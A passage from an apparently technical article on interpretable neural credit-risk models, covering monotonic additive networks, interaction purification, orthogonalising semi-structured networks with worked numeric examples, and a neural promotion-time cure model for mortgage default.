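f′(x) is the slope of the curve, and the sum runs over evenly spaced points along it. A rising curve adds no penalty, while a falling one adds more the steeper it falls. The designer retrains with a larger λ until the penalty disappears. Checking that no curve falls takes one pass along each, though this could miss a dip narrower than the spacing between points. The same check is hard in a full network, because the slope for one variable depends on all the others.

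Chen and Ye add a second condition that credit modellers often overlook, which is that longer delays in payment should raise predicted risk at least as steeply as shorter ones. The Give Me Some Credit dataset counts late payments of 30–59 days, 60–89 days and 90 days or more as separate variables. Each curve in the unconstrained model rose as it should, but the one for 30–59 days rose faster than the one for 60–89 days. A customer already 30 days late would have improved their score by waiting another month to pay. A second penalty, on the difference between the two slopes, removed the anomaly.

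These constraints guarantee the direction of an effect but not its size. In the constrained Taiwan model, predicted risk hardly rises after two months' arrears, which Chen and Ye consider wrong. A validator would still have to decide whether that matters, perhaps by checking whether being two months behind is already enough for a refusal.

Most of the evidence on how monotonicity constraints affect predictive performance comes from boosted trees. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, trained constrained and unconstrained versions on five datasets. The constraints usually reduced AUC by less than 0.2% on the large datasets, but by 2–3% on smaller ones with many constrained variables, or about 0.02 on an AUC of 0.78. That is a real loss for a small lender, but perhaps an acceptable one if the alternative is a model it can't defend.

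Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, points out that boosted trees with monotone constraints, given hand-made summaries such as average or peak utilisation, already guarantee that more exposure never lowers the score. A fair test of a monotonic network would compare it with these trees rather than with an unconstrained network. On simulated histories, a network that learned its own summaries gained up to 0.019 AUC over the trees where the analyst's summaries gave past exposure the wrong weight. With well-chosen summaries, the two were about equal. The network also couldn't learn the longest unbroken run of months over a limit, a summary that an analyst can add by hand.

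### Adding a few interactions

The next step is to allow pairs of variables a joint effect, while keeping the number of pairs small enough for people to examine each one:

logit = β + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k)

A two-variable effect can still be shown on a page as a coloured grid. GAMI-Net, by Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2021), uses a small network for each term. It trains the single-variable networks first and drops the unimportant ones. It then looks for pairs of variables that explain the remaining variation, considering only pairs in which at least one variable has kept its own effect. Finally, it adjusts all the remaining terms together.

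Interactions may add little on consumer loans. The Explainable Boosting Machine uses the same formula with small trees instead of networks, and on the Lending Club data it reached an AUC of 0.674, slightly above boosted trees. When Schwartz and colleagues allowed it up to nine pairwise interactions, none of their measures improved by more than 0.4%. Ten of the 87 variables gave nearly all the accuracy.

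Chen and Ye (2022), in *Generalized Gloves of Neural Additive Models* (the word should presumably be "groves"), start from the other end and ask how little of the model needs to be neural. Each variable gets a plain coefficient, a curve of its own, or a place in a small group whose members may interact:

logit = α + Σ β_u x_u + Σ f_v(x_v)

The second sum runs over single variables and groups. The procedure begins with a logistic regression and, at each step, moves the variable that helps most into a network, until the model is about as good as a full network. It then tests every pair of these variables for an interaction. For variables i and j, it fits the sum of two networks, one without i as an input and one without j. Such a sum can express everything except a joint effect of i and j, so if accuracy doesn't drop, the pair doesn't interact.

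On the Taiwan data, only two of the 23 variables, the credit limit and the most recent repayment status, needed curves, and they didn't interact. The AUC was 0.766, against 0.759 for the full network and 0.721 for logistic regression. The linear part still included gender and marital status, which a US lender couldn't use. Chen and Ye's other paper left them out, along with age and education, and lost no accuracy.

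Interactions did matter in the second dataset, which covers 7,027 Polish companies, 271 of which went bankrupt. Logistic regression scored 0.677, the neural additive model 0.885, and the grove 0.907, almost the same as the full network's 0.908. The grove needed one interacting pair, which was operating profit relative to financial expenses and operating expenses relative to liabilities. Higher operating expenses meant more risk for most firms, but the effect reversed for the 10% with the highest profit ratio. Checking the network's second derivatives, a common shortcut for finding interactions, missed this pair because the profit ratio is below 10 for about three-quarters of firms but above two million for one firm.

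Such an outlier also badly distorts a logistic regression on raw ratios, so 0.677 is a weak baseline. The test set, a fifth of the data, would have held only about 54 bankruptcies. A validator would want to see the reversal repeated in new data and explained before the bank relied on it.

### The attribution problem in additive models

Once a model contains interactions, its terms are no longer unique. The logit in the two-variable example can take either of these forms:

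logit = −4 + 0.8u + 0.5d + 0.6ud

logit = −4 + 1.4u + 0.5d + 0.6u(d − 1)

Multiplying out the second form gives the first, so both assign the same PD to everyone. For the refused applicant with u = 1 and d = 2, the first attributes 0.8 to utilisation, 1.0 to debt-to-income and 1.2 to the interaction. The second attributes 1.4, 1.0 and 0.6, so the largest factor changes from the interaction to utilisation. The data cannot determine which version is right, and training will produce one or the other more or less by accident.

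The standard solution is a rule from functional ANOVA, which splits a function into main effects and interactions. An interaction must average zero over either of its variables when the other is held fixed, and each main effect must average zero over the population. In the second version, the average of 0.6u(d − 1) over all values of d is −0.6u, provided that average debt is the same at every level of utilisation. Because −0.6u depends only on utilisation, it moves to the main effect, and 1.4u becomes 0.8u again. This procedure, called purification, repeats the step for both variables until nothing is left to move. It changes no prediction and gives the same result for every starting version.

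The result does depend on the population, however. People who use a lot of their credit tend to have more debt. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and both variables follow a bell curve. Some of what looked like an interaction is then predictable from either variable alone, and purification moves it into the main effects:

| Contribution for u = 1, d = 2 | No correlation | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
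| Constant | −4.00 | −3.70 |
| Utilisation | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Debt-to-income | 1.00 | 1.72 |
| Interaction | 1.20 | 0.18 |
| Logit | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The model and the applicant are the same in both columns, so the rule gives a unique answer only for a stated population, which the lender has to choose and record. GAMI-Net only discourages overlap between an interaction and the main effects of its variables, by penalising any correlation between them during training.

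Even a purified interaction is easy to misread, because it is only a correction to the sum of the main effects. Schwartz and colleagues found that the interaction between loan amount and income in their model seemed to make high earners with small loans riskier than low earners with large ones, and they took this as a reason to use fewer variables and interactions. But high earners with small loans may well have had the lowest total risk, with a correction that made them slightly less safe than the two main effects implied. A validator should look at the sum of all three terms before calling the pattern absurd.

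### Subscales and rules

Two other forms stay closer to what scorecard builders already do. The two-layer additive risk model in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* sorts the variables by theme and builds a small scorecard for each theme. With σ for the conversion from logit to probability:

r_k = σ(b_k + points for the variables in theme k)

PD = σ(b + w₁r₁ + … + w₁₀r₁₀)

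The home-equity model has ten themes, such as delinquency and length of credit history, with one to four variables in each. It is structured like a small neural network, except that each hidden unit is a named theme that uses only its own variables. Step-shaped effects with non-negative points ensure that predicted risk moves in the expected direction as each variable changes. Each theme's output r_k lies between 0 and 1, so the theme can add at most w_k to the logit, however bad the record. Variables in the same theme can therefore dampen each other's effects, but on the logit scale a variable in one theme can't change the effect of a variable in another.

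The model's AUC was around 0.80 on about 10,000 applications, about as good as or better than that of the ordinary neural networks, and it won a recognition award from FICO. But the reasons it produces need editing. For one demonstration applicant, the third reason was an average account age of 48 months or less, and the fourth was an average account age of 69 months or less. Regulation B requires principal reasons, and the fourth repeats the third.

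Penalised logistic tree regression, introduced by Dumitrescu and colleagues in 2022, adds simple rules to a logistic regression:

logit = β₀ + Σ β_j x_j + Σ γ_j v_j + Σ δ_jk z_jk

Each v_j is 1 if a variable exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Each z_jk is 1 if one variable is below its threshold and another is above its own, such as income below 3,000 and utilisation above 80%. Decision trees with one or two splits choose the thresholds, and a penalty on the coefficients removes rules that add too little to the fit. A credit department can read the resulting list of coefficients line by line. The interactions are all-or-nothing, so the example rule can apply in full at an income of 2,999 but not at 3,001. On the Lending Club data, the model was less accurate than both boosted trees and the Explainable Boosting Machine.

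### Rewriting an ordinary network as many linear ones

Instead of restricting the network, a lender can train an unrestricted one of a suitable kind and rewrite it exactly. In a ReLU network, whose hidden units replace negative results with zero, every unit is either switched off or plainly linear for a given applicant, so the whole network reduces to one linear formula. Take a network with a single unit of this kind:

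logit = −4 + 0.8u + 0.5d + 1.2 × max(0, u + d − 2)

When u + d is below 2, the unit is off, and the formula is −4 + 0.8u + 0.5d. Above 2, it is −6.4 + 2.0u + 1.7d. The refused applicant falls in the second region and gets a logit of −1.0, the same as before. A deep network works the same way, with one region for each pattern of units that are on and off. Software can multiply out the weights for each pattern and list the resulting coefficients.

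Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues turned this into a set of tools for inspecting a trained network in *Unwrapping the Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020), and tried them on benchmark data and a home-lending credit-risk model. They also merge local models to simplify the network, which helps because a large network can have a great many regions, some with so few borrowers that their coefficients reflect little but chance. A validator can look for those regions and treat decisions there with suspicion, which is hard to do with an ordinary network.

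The local formula is exact, but it does not settle how much each variable contributed to an applicant's score. In the example, the local coefficients give 2.0 for utilisation and 3.4 for debts, 5.4 in all, yet the applicant's logit is only 3.0 above that of the average applicant. The difference of 2.4 comes from the fall in the constant from −4 to −6.4, which is not attributed to either variable. The lender still has to decide how to divide the 3.0 between the two reasons.

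### Matching the form to the data and the duty

A lender can narrow the choice with little effort by fitting a well-prepared scorecard, a neural additive model and a full network to the same data, then testing all three on later loans. If the scorecard predicts about as well as the others, there is little reason to change. If only the additive model matches the network, the scorecard did worse because it lacked the additive model's curves. If the network still predicts better than both, the lender can add interactions between pairs of variables to the additive model, one at a time, and see whether a few of them close the gap.

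| Form | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | Few borrowers or very few defaults | Interactions only through separate scorecards |
| Monotonic neural additive model | Tens of thousands of borrowers; reasons variable by variable | No interactions |
| GAMI-Net, groves | A few interactions that a validator can study one by one | Contributions depend on the purification rule and population |
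| Two-layer risk model | Credit-file data that fall into natural themes | Little interaction between themes |
| Tree-enriched logistic regression | A team that wants a list of coefficients and rules | Cliff edges at thresholds |
| ReLU network as local linear models | Validation of a network that already exists | Many regions; no ready-made reasons for applicants |

The duty to explain decisions to applicants favours purely additive models. For a US notice, the lender can apply the commentary's averaging methods to the curves as it would to a scorecard. For a European explanation, it can calculate how far the logit must fall for approval and read the necessary change in utilisation off the curve. Monotonicity ensures that the suggested change is in the right direction. If the model includes interactions, both tasks also require the lender to decide how to divide the joint terms among the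 variables.

None of these forms works well for data that don't fit in a table. An additive model of ten thousand individual transactions would have ten thousand curves, too many for anyone to read. Semi-structured models, such as FINDR by Medina-Olivares and colleagues, are meant for this case. They can also suit a lender whose validators insist on the old coefficients while a full network remains clearly more accurate. The readable share of a prediction may be small, though. In the hybrid by Kanziga and colleagues, the logistic regression supplied at least 90% of the prediction for only 6.3% of borrowers in the Taiwan data. That figure also depends on how the prediction is divided between the regression and the correction, the same ambiguity that purification resolves for interactions.

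## Separating the linear part of the score from the neural part

For a table of n borrowers, a semi-structured model has the form

logit = Xβ + Uγ

X has one row per borrower and one column per structured variable, such as utilisation, plus a column of ones for the intercept. Multiplying a borrower's row by the coefficients β gives the structured part of their logit. U also has one row per borrower, but its columns are the outputs of the network's last hidden layer and, unlike those of X, have no names. The weights γ combine these outputs into a single number. The network's inputs may be the same variables as in X, other variables, or text.

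The lender would like to publish β and treat Uγ as a correction to it, but this doesn't work straight after training because β could have taken almost any value without changing any borrower's PD.

### Why ordinary training leaves the coefficients arbitrary

A network that can learn curves and interactions can also learn a straight line. Suppose the best-fitting logit is −4 + 0.8u + 0.5d, with u for card utilisation and d for debt-to-income as before, and the network also takes u as an input. The structured part might contain all of 0.8u, or 0.3u while the network supplies 0.5u. It might even contain −0.2u while the network supplies 1.0u, in which case anyone reading the coefficients would conclude that heavy card use makes default less likely. As with the interaction terms of an additive model, the data can't tell these versions apart. *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression* (Rügamer,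 Kolb and Klein, 2021) points out that any amount of a linear effect can move between the two parts.

A simple simulation in *deepregression* (Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues, 2021), a paper on software for such models, reproduces the problem. It generated 1,000 observations in which the outcome was 2x plus noise, and gave x to both the linear and neural parts. The estimated linear coefficient was 0.907. With the correction described below, it was 2.002, close to the 2.010 from a plain linear regression. In an application to motion-sensor data in *A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks* (2024), the interpretable part showed no effect until the researchers corrected it.

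Rügamer (2023), in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks*, gives a formal definition. The structured part is identified if there is no vector ξ, with one entry per borrower and at least one entry different from zero, for which

logit = (Xβ − ξ) + (Uγ + ξ)

and the new division fits the data as well as the old one. Since ξ cancels, the total never changes, so the definition only makes sense if both new parts are ones that the model could have produced. Xβ − ξ has to be another weighted sum of the structured variables, and Uγ + ξ has to be another permitted output of the network. An unrestricted network can produce nearly any output, so many such vectors exist. The way out is to restrict what the network may contribute.

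The definition covers only the structured part. Many different sets of network weights produce the same Uγ, but this doesn't matter because nobody needs to interpret them.

### Removing the overlap

Orthogonalisation removes from the network's output everything that a weighted sum of the structured variables could reproduce. This amounts to regressing each column of U on X by ordinary least squares and keeping only the residuals.

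In matrix form, the fitted values from regressing any column v on X are Pv, where

P = X(X′X)⁻¹X′

and the residuals are (I − P)v, where I is the identity matrix. Software usually gets P from a QR decomposition, which writes X as the product of two matrices. Q has as many columns as X, each of length one and at right angles to the others, and R is a square matrix with zeros below its diagonal. Because Q′Q = I, substituting QR for X gives

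P = QR(R′R)⁻¹R′Q′ = QQ′

This avoids inverting X′X, which is numerically delicate when variables are strongly correlated, as credit variables often are. The model becomes

logit = Xβ + (I − P)Uγ

It needs more borrowers than columns in X, and no structured variable may be an exact combination of the others.

This division is unique. Regressing X on itself reproduces it exactly, so PX = X, and regressing residuals on X gives fitted values of zero, so P(I − P) = 0. Suppose we could move some ξ from the linear part to the neural part. Xβ − ξ must still be a weighted sum of the structured variables, which requires Pξ = ξ. The neural part must still be orthogonal to those variables, which requires Pξ = 0. Both hold only if ξ is zero.

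After orthogonalisation, multiplying the full logit by P gives Xβ, so β is what the lender would get by regressing that logit on the structured variables by least squares. This makes β the best linear summary of the fitted score in the least-squares sense. A logistic regression fitted directly to the defaults could give somewhat different coefficients, because its fitting criterion weights borrowers unequally.

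The guarantee holds only for one fitted logit and one set of borrowers. Retraining from different starting weights can produce a slightly different logit and so different coefficients. Medina-Olivares and colleagues, who use the projection in FINDR, call identifiability only a necessary condition for interpretation. Even when the coefficients are identifiable, they may change with the mix of applicants, and the neural residual may be large.

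Orthogonalisation does not make the coefficients accurate either. Rügamer and colleagues simulated 1,500 observations of ten variables, whose true linear effects ranged from 0.2 to 2. The typical error in the estimated effects was 0.0145 with a continuous outcome and little noise, and 0.69 with a yes/no outcome, as in lending. They call these errors reasonably small relative to the effects, but an error of 0.69 could easily reorder the reasons in a letter to an applicant.

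When the network uses variables that the structured part lacks, the projection can also attribute their effects to correlated variables in the structured part. Suppose the network adds 1.0 to the logit for each standard deviation by which an account is newer than average, and account newness has a correlation of 0.5 with utilisation. Leaving other variables aside, the projection then adds 0.5 to the utilisation coefficient. For an applicant with u = 1 and an account of average age, this attributes an extra 0.5 to utilisation and leaves a neural residual of −0.5 that cancels it. The PD is still right, but the utilisation term includes the effect of a new account that this applicant doesn't have.

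### A worked example with five applicants

Let x be the loan amount that an applicant requests, in standard deviations from the average, and take five applicants with x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Suppose training has produced

logit = −6 + 0.3x + (x² + 0.5x)

with the network's output in brackets. Regressing that output on a constant and x gives a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 2. Those move to the structured part, and x² − 2 stays with the network:

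| x | Network output, x² + 0.5x | Moved to the structured part, 2 + 0.5x | Neural residual, x² − 2 | Logit before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2 | −3.6 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | −5.8 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | −2 | −6.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −1 | −4.2 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2 | −0.4 |

The formula is now −4 + 0.8x + (x² − 2), where the residual in brackets averages zero and is uncorrelated with x. No prediction has changed, and the applicant with x = 2 still has a PD of 40%. But the published coefficient has risen from 0.3 to 0.8, so one more standard deviation appears to multiply the odds of default by 2.2 instead of 1.35.

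Even the corrected coefficient does not describe how the score responds to x for any particular applicant. For example, going from x = −2 to x = −1 lowers the logit by 2.2, although the coefficient is positive.

Now suppose the lender has never granted small loans, because they don't cover its fixed costs, and so has records only for x = 0, 1 and 2. The network's outputs there are 0, 1.5 and 5, and the regression gives a slope of 2.5 and an intercept of −0.33. If the lender had instead granted only loans of average size or less, the slope would be −1.5. The same fitted model then has three different sets of coefficients:

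| Borrowers used for the projection | Moved into the coefficient | Published coefficient | Published intercept | Neural residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.5 | 0.8 | −4.00 | x² − 2 |
| x = 0, 1, 2 | 2.5 | 2.8 | −6.33 | x² − 2x + 0.33 |
| x = −2, −1, 0 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −6.33 | x² + 2x + 0.33 |

Every row gives the same PD for any x. Yet a validator would conclude from the second row that a larger loan multiplies the odds of default by 16 per standard deviation, and from the third that it cuts them by 70%. With one structured variable, the amount that moves between the network and the linear coefficient is the covariance between x and the network's output, divided by the variance of x, and both depend on who is in the sample. If the network had learned only a straight line, this amount would be the same in any sample, so the coefficient depends on the sample only when the network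 has learned a nonlinear effect.

This matters in lending because a lender learns whether someone repays only if it gives them the loan. A projection over past borrowers therefore yields coefficients that summarise the score for accepted applicants, while the people owed an explanation are the ones the lender refused. However, the projection uses only the applicants' variables and the network's outputs, not whether anyone defaulted, so a lender that has kept the data of refused applicants can carry it out over everyone who applied. The coefficients will then summarise the score correctly, but the score itself may be wrong for types of applicant whom the lender has always refused, because the network's outputs for them are extrapolations.

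The coefficient also depends on whether the projection includes an intercept. Rügamer and colleagues leave it out by default in the deepregression software because they consider an intercept hard to interpret in such a model. On x = 0, 1 and 2, leaving it out would move 2.3 into the coefficient instead of 2.5. FINDR includes the intercept. Anyone comparing coefficients from two implementations should check this setting, and a lender should record it next to the population it used.

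### Projecting at every training step

Rügamer and colleagues built the projection into the network as a layer, a technique Rügamer later named online orthogonalisation. The layer computes a new P from each small batch of borrowers used in training. Training adjusts β, γ and the network's inner weights together, passing the errors back through the projection. *The Deep Promotion Time Cure Model* (Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Klein, 2023) brought this technique to credit data, modelling when mortgage borrowers default while allowing for those who never will.

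Rügamer proves that, with more borrowers than structured columns, the restricted model can produce every logit that the unrestricted one can. The rewriting in the five-applicant example shows why, since β can represent any linear effect that the projection removes from the network. In practice, the difficulties come from the batches.

If a batch contains only the applicants with x = 0 and x = 2, the line 2.5x fits the network's outputs of 0 and 5 exactly, so the residuals are zero and the network contributes nothing. The same happens whenever the batch has no more borrowers than X has columns. A structured part with 23 variables and an intercept has 24 columns, so a batch of 24 removes the neural part entirely, and a batch of 32 leaves it only 8 independent directions. For FINDR, Medina-Olivares and colleagues searched batch sizes from 32 to 256. Two of their eight datasets have 32 and 51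 variables, so if the software computed P batch by batch, the network would have contributed nothing in either at the smallest batch size. Including large batch sizes in the search can avoid this.

If the projection stays on when the lender scores new applicants, each person's PD depends on who else is in the batch. A lender that scores applicants one at a time would lose the neural part entirely, because a batch of one is never larger than the number of columns. Rügamer shows that the extra error shrinks in inverse proportion to the batch size, and confirms this in a simulation with batch sizes from 1 to 10,000.

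His remedy is to switch the projection off for scoring, on the argument that the network will by then have learned features unrelated to the structured variables, leaving nothing to remove. This always gave the lowest error in his simulation, but the network there did not take the structured variables as inputs, so its output had no linear effect of theirs to remove. In a credit model, both parts usually use the same variables. The projection then removes any linear effect from the network's raw output before the training loss is calculated, so minimising the loss does not force that effect out of the raw output. Suppose online training produces −4 + 0.8x for the structured part and a raw network output of x² + 0.5x, which the projection turns into x² − 2. With the projection off, an applicant with x = 2 gets a logit of 2.6 instead of −0.4, and a PD of 93% instead of 40%. A lender that trains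 online should therefore store a fixed adjustment for use in scoring, or at least compare its PDs with the projection on and off over a large batch.

Online orthogonalisation also slows training. In Rügamer's experiments, the additional training steps rose roughly in line with the number of structured variables, and with ten variables the online version needed several times as many steps as an unrestricted one.

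### Projecting once, after training

Post-hoc orthogonalisation leaves training alone. It relies on the observation that the ambiguity affects β but not the logit. An unrestricted network can find the same logit as a restricted one, so whatever linear effect the data support must be in there somewhere, and the lender only has to collect it afterwards. For a large loan book, P itself would be unmanageable. With 150,000 borrowers it has 22.5 billion entries, or about 180 gigabytes at the usual precision. Rügamer therefore gives a version that works through the data in batches and never builds P:

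1. Train the semi-structured model with no restriction.
2. Pass each batch of borrowers through the trained network and store its contribution to their logits, ζ = Uγ.
3. Add up X′X over all batches to get a matrix H, and add up X′ζ to get a vector s.
4. Calculate the adjustment α = H⁻¹s.
5. Replace β with β + α, and replace each borrower's neural contribution ζ with ζ − Xα.

The method adds Xα to the linear part and subtracts it from the neural part, so predictions don't change. Splitting the data into batches doesn't affect the result, because each batch only adds to running totals. Suppose the five applicants arrive in two batches, x = −2 and −1, then x = 0, 1 and 2. In online training, the first batch would have erased the neural part, because it has no more rows than X has columns. With running totals, the two batches together give 5 applicants, zero for x, 10 for x², 10 for ζ and 5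 for xζ. The adjustment is 10/5 = 2 for the intercept and 5/10 = 0.5 for the coefficient, as before. The method needs one pass over the data and very little memory, and Rügamer ran it on a public record of US flights that originally had about 120 million rows.

Scoring a new applicant requires only the stored β + α and α. For an applicant with structured variables x* and network output ζ*:

structured part = x*′(β + α)

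neural residual = ζ* − x*′α

For a new applicant with x = 1.5, the raw network output is 2.25 + 0.75 = 3.0. The stored adjustment is 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.75, which leaves a residual of 0.25. The structured part is −4 + 0.8 × 1.5 = −2.8, so the logit is −2.8 + 0.25 = −2.55 and the PD is 7.2%. The original formula gives the same PD, and no other applicant affects the result. If the lender recalculates α on a newer population, the published coefficients will change but the PDs will not. The lender should therefore keep α fixed for as long as it uses the model and treat any update as a change to the documentation.

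The two methods give mostly similar results for the structured part. Rügamer simulated data with known coefficients between −2.5 and 2.5. Without correction, the typical error was in most cases above 1.5, about the average size of a coefficient. Both methods reduced it sharply, although online training sometimes failed to converge and left larger errors.

They differ much more in prediction. Rügamer compared them on six small public datasets, using the mean squared error on held-out data averaged over ten splits. These are the results for the larger networks:

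| Dataset | Observations | Additive model, no network | Network alone | Online | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 1,503 | 119 | 22 | 113 | 14 |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Diabetes | 442 | 140 | 63 | 120 | 57 |
| Energy | 768 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Forest fires | 517 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Yacht | 308 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

On the Airfoil data, the online error was 113 and the post-hoc error was 14. The online error is close to that of an additive model with no network, and Rügamer reports that the neural part had shrunk almost to zero. In his fuller results, for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, the gap is wider, at 110 against 3.4. Small batches may partly explain the gap, since the structured part consisted of curves, each taking up several columns.

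The benchmark is good evidence that online orthogonalisation can disable the network unnoticed, but weaker evidence of how often this would happen in lending. All six datasets are much smaller than a typical loan book, none has a yes/no outcome, and on two of them the choice of method hardly mattered. A lender with 100,000 borrowers, 20 structured columns and batches of 256 would face much less risk. But the post-hoc method is simpler to run and can't lose accuracy through the projection, so a lender would need a particular reason to choose the online one.

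Both methods are still limited when X has more columns than there are borrowers, because the structured variables can then reproduce any output and leave nothing for the neural residual. Orthogonalising during training removes the network's contribution in this case. Doing it after training leaves the PDs unchanged, but all of each logit counts as structured and is spread over coefficients that the data can't uniquely determine.

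### Curves in the structured part

The structured part can include curves as well as straight lines. A spline is a smooth curve built from several simple overlapping pieces, perhaps ten for each variable. Each piece becomes a column of X with its own coefficient, so the projection works as before and now removes from the network every curve that the pieces can form. *Semi-structured multi-state delinquency model for mortgage default* (Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and colleagues, 2026) uses an X with an intercept, linear terms, spline pieces and, where needed, columns for differences between individual borrowers. If a variable has both a linear term and a curve, Rügamer and colleagues first orthogonalise the curve against the line, so that the curve shows only the departure from the line.

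Adding curves changes what the network is left with. Recall the model with the interaction, −4 + 0.8u + 0.5d + 0.6ud, and the refused applicant with u = 1 and d = 2. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two variables, both following a bell curve, the logit divides as follows:

| Contribution | Straight lines in the structured part | Curves in the structured part |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −3.70 | −3.70 |
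| Utilisation | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Debt-to-income | 1.00 | 1.72 |
| Neural residual | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Logit | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The right-hand column matches the result of purification for an additive model with interactions, because the projection there applies the same rule from functional ANOVA. The network appears to account for a large part of the refusal when X contains only straight lines, but it is a minor correction when X includes curves, and debt-to-income is then by far the main reason. Both divisions are unique, and they differ because of what the lender chose to put in X.

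Curves bring their own difficulty, known as over-orthogonalisation. Ten free pieces can follow every wobble in the data, so statisticians normally fit splines with a penalty on roughness, which keeps the curve smooth. The plain projection ignores the penalty. It takes out of the network every shape that the pieces could possibly form, including jagged ones that the penalty would have kept out of the structured curve, and the curve becomes too wiggly as a result. Both the online and the plain post-hoc method have this fault. Rügamer corrects the post-hoc version by including the penalty in the adjustment:

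α = (X′X + λK)⁻¹X′ζ

The matrix K measures roughness, and λ sets how strongly to penalise it. The lender can reuse the λ from training or choose a new one by fitting the network's output with standard smoothing software. In Rügamer's simulations, the penalised version recovered the true curves better than the unpenalised version in some cases, and the unpenalised version usually did better than online training.

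The correction weakens the guarantee, however. With a penalty, the adjustment no longer removes all of a wiggly effect from the network, so the final curve depends partly on how training divided that effect. Shapes that the penalty does not affect, usually straight lines, are still uniquely assigned. A validator can therefore check whether a bend in the published curve is real by training the model several times and seeing whether the bend recurs.

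### Taking apart a model of any kind

Unlike online orthogonalisation, the post-hoc method doesn't need the columns of X before training starts, so it can also separate parts that the network learns for itself, such as the curves of a neural additive model. Rügamer tried this on Covid-19 infection rates in the United States, with a model that combined learned curves and an unrestricted network. The adjustment smoothed some of the learned curves. Where a curve had failed to train and showed no trend, the adjustment could recover only what the learned shapes could express.

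Schmid, Köhler and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving interpretable machine learning by functional decomposition of black-box models*, extend the idea to models of any type, including boosted trees. They collect the trained model's predictions for a sample of cases and fit a neural additive model to them, with added terms for pairs of variables and, if needed, larger groups. They do not use the real outcomes to fit this copy, and overfitting is not a concern because the copy only has to match the original model as closely as possible. They average several copies trained from different starting weights. Finally, they orthogonalise in stages, first moving whatever smaller groups can express out of the largest groups, then moving whatever single variables can express out of the pairs.

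The result satisfies stacked orthogonality, meaning that the sum of all effects at one level is uncorrelated with the sum of all effects at the levels below. The variance of the predictions then divides between the levels without overlap, and Schmid and colleagues call the share from single variables and pairs the model's degree of interpretability. In their random forest predicting the biological condition of streams around Chesapeake Bay, single variables alone accounted for 90.8% of the variance. In the two-variable credit model with u and d uncorrelated, single variables account for 71% of the variance in the logit and the interaction for 29%. The refused applicant's logit was 3.0 above the average applicant's, and the interaction contributed 1.2 of that, or 40%. Shares of variance are averages over a population, so the shares for an unusual applicant can differ from them considerably.

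Like any explanation computed after training, the copy is not the model that decided the application, so the lender has to show how far the two differ, especially for applicants near the cut-off. A second obstacle is the number of terms, because each added variable creates many new pairs and larger groups of variables. When there are many variables, Schmid and colleagues recommend naming the effects of interest in advance and putting everything else into one remainder. The lender then has a structured part and an opaque remainder, and still has to choose the population over which to separate them.

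## Fitting the separated model to mortgage histories

A single PD for a 30-year mortgage doesn't show when the borrower is likely to default, and a default in year two usually costs the lender more than one in year twenty, when much of the loan has been repaid. Lenders therefore use survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen. *Time to default in credit scoring using survival analysis* gives the ability to predict timing as the method's advantage over predicting only whether an applicant will default. Many survival models imply that every borrower would eventually default. Most mortgage borrowers never do, so some researchers use cure models, which allow for a share of borrowers who will never default. The name comes from medicine, where some patients never relapse.

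According to *Discrete-time Survival Models with Neural Networks* (2024), most survival models in credit risk are linear, which makes them easy to interpret but unable to capture curves and interactions. In *Deep Learning for Mortgage Risk*, Sirignano, Sadhwani and Giesecke (2015) instead trained an unrestricted network with five hidden layers on over 120 million US mortgages from 1995 to 2014. The network used 272 variables to predict which of seven states a loan would be in, from up to date to foreclosed or repaid early. State unemployment had more explanatory power than any other variable, and its effect depended on house prices. Rising prices reduced late payment much more where unemployment was high than elsewhere, and unemployment hardly mattered once prices had doubled, an interaction that a sum of separate curves can't represent.

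Two later studies combined a network with readable coefficients and used online orthogonalisation to separate the two. Both used data from Freddie Mac, a company that buys mortgages from US lenders and publishes the loans' repayment records.

### A model with borrowers who never default

In 2023, Medina-Olivares and colleagues built a network into the promotion time cure model. In the standard form of that model, the share of borrowers who have not defaulted by loan age t is

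S(t) = exp(−θF(t))

One can picture each borrower as facing a random number of possible causes of default, θ on average, and defaulting when the first of them strikes. F(t), the share of causes that strike by age t, rises from 0 to 1. The probability that a borrower has no causes, and so never defaults, is e^(−θ). If θ is 0.02 and half of all causes strike within three years, about 1% of borrowers default in that time, about another 1% default later and the rest never default.

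The borrower's variables affect θ, and the standard form adds up their contributions on the scale of log θ instead of the logit. When default is rare, the two scales nearly coincide. A θ of 0.02 has a logarithm of −3.91, and the corresponding 1.98% chance of ever defaulting has a logit of −3.90. A coefficient of 0.8 therefore still multiplies the odds of ever defaulting by a little over 2.2, and a reader can treat it much like a coefficient in a logistic regression. The semi-structured version adds the orthogonalised network to the coefficients on this scale:

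log θ = Xβ + (I − P)Uγ

In a simulation, the model recovered the coefficients that had generated the data. Medina-Olivares and colleagues then trained it on 149,561 Freddie Mac loans and tested it on a later cohort:

| Model | AUC on the later cohort |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0.853 |
| With a network, orthogonalised | 0.863 |
| With a network, not orthogonalised | 0.883 |

The network improved the AUC by 0.030 when trained without orthogonalisation and by 0.010 with it, so orthogonalisation removed two-thirds of the gain. The orthogonalised model ranked borrowers slightly better than the linear model, but its Brier score was no better, so its predicted probabilities were no more accurate. For a lender that sets interest rates or reserves from these probabilities, their accuracy matters more than the ranking.

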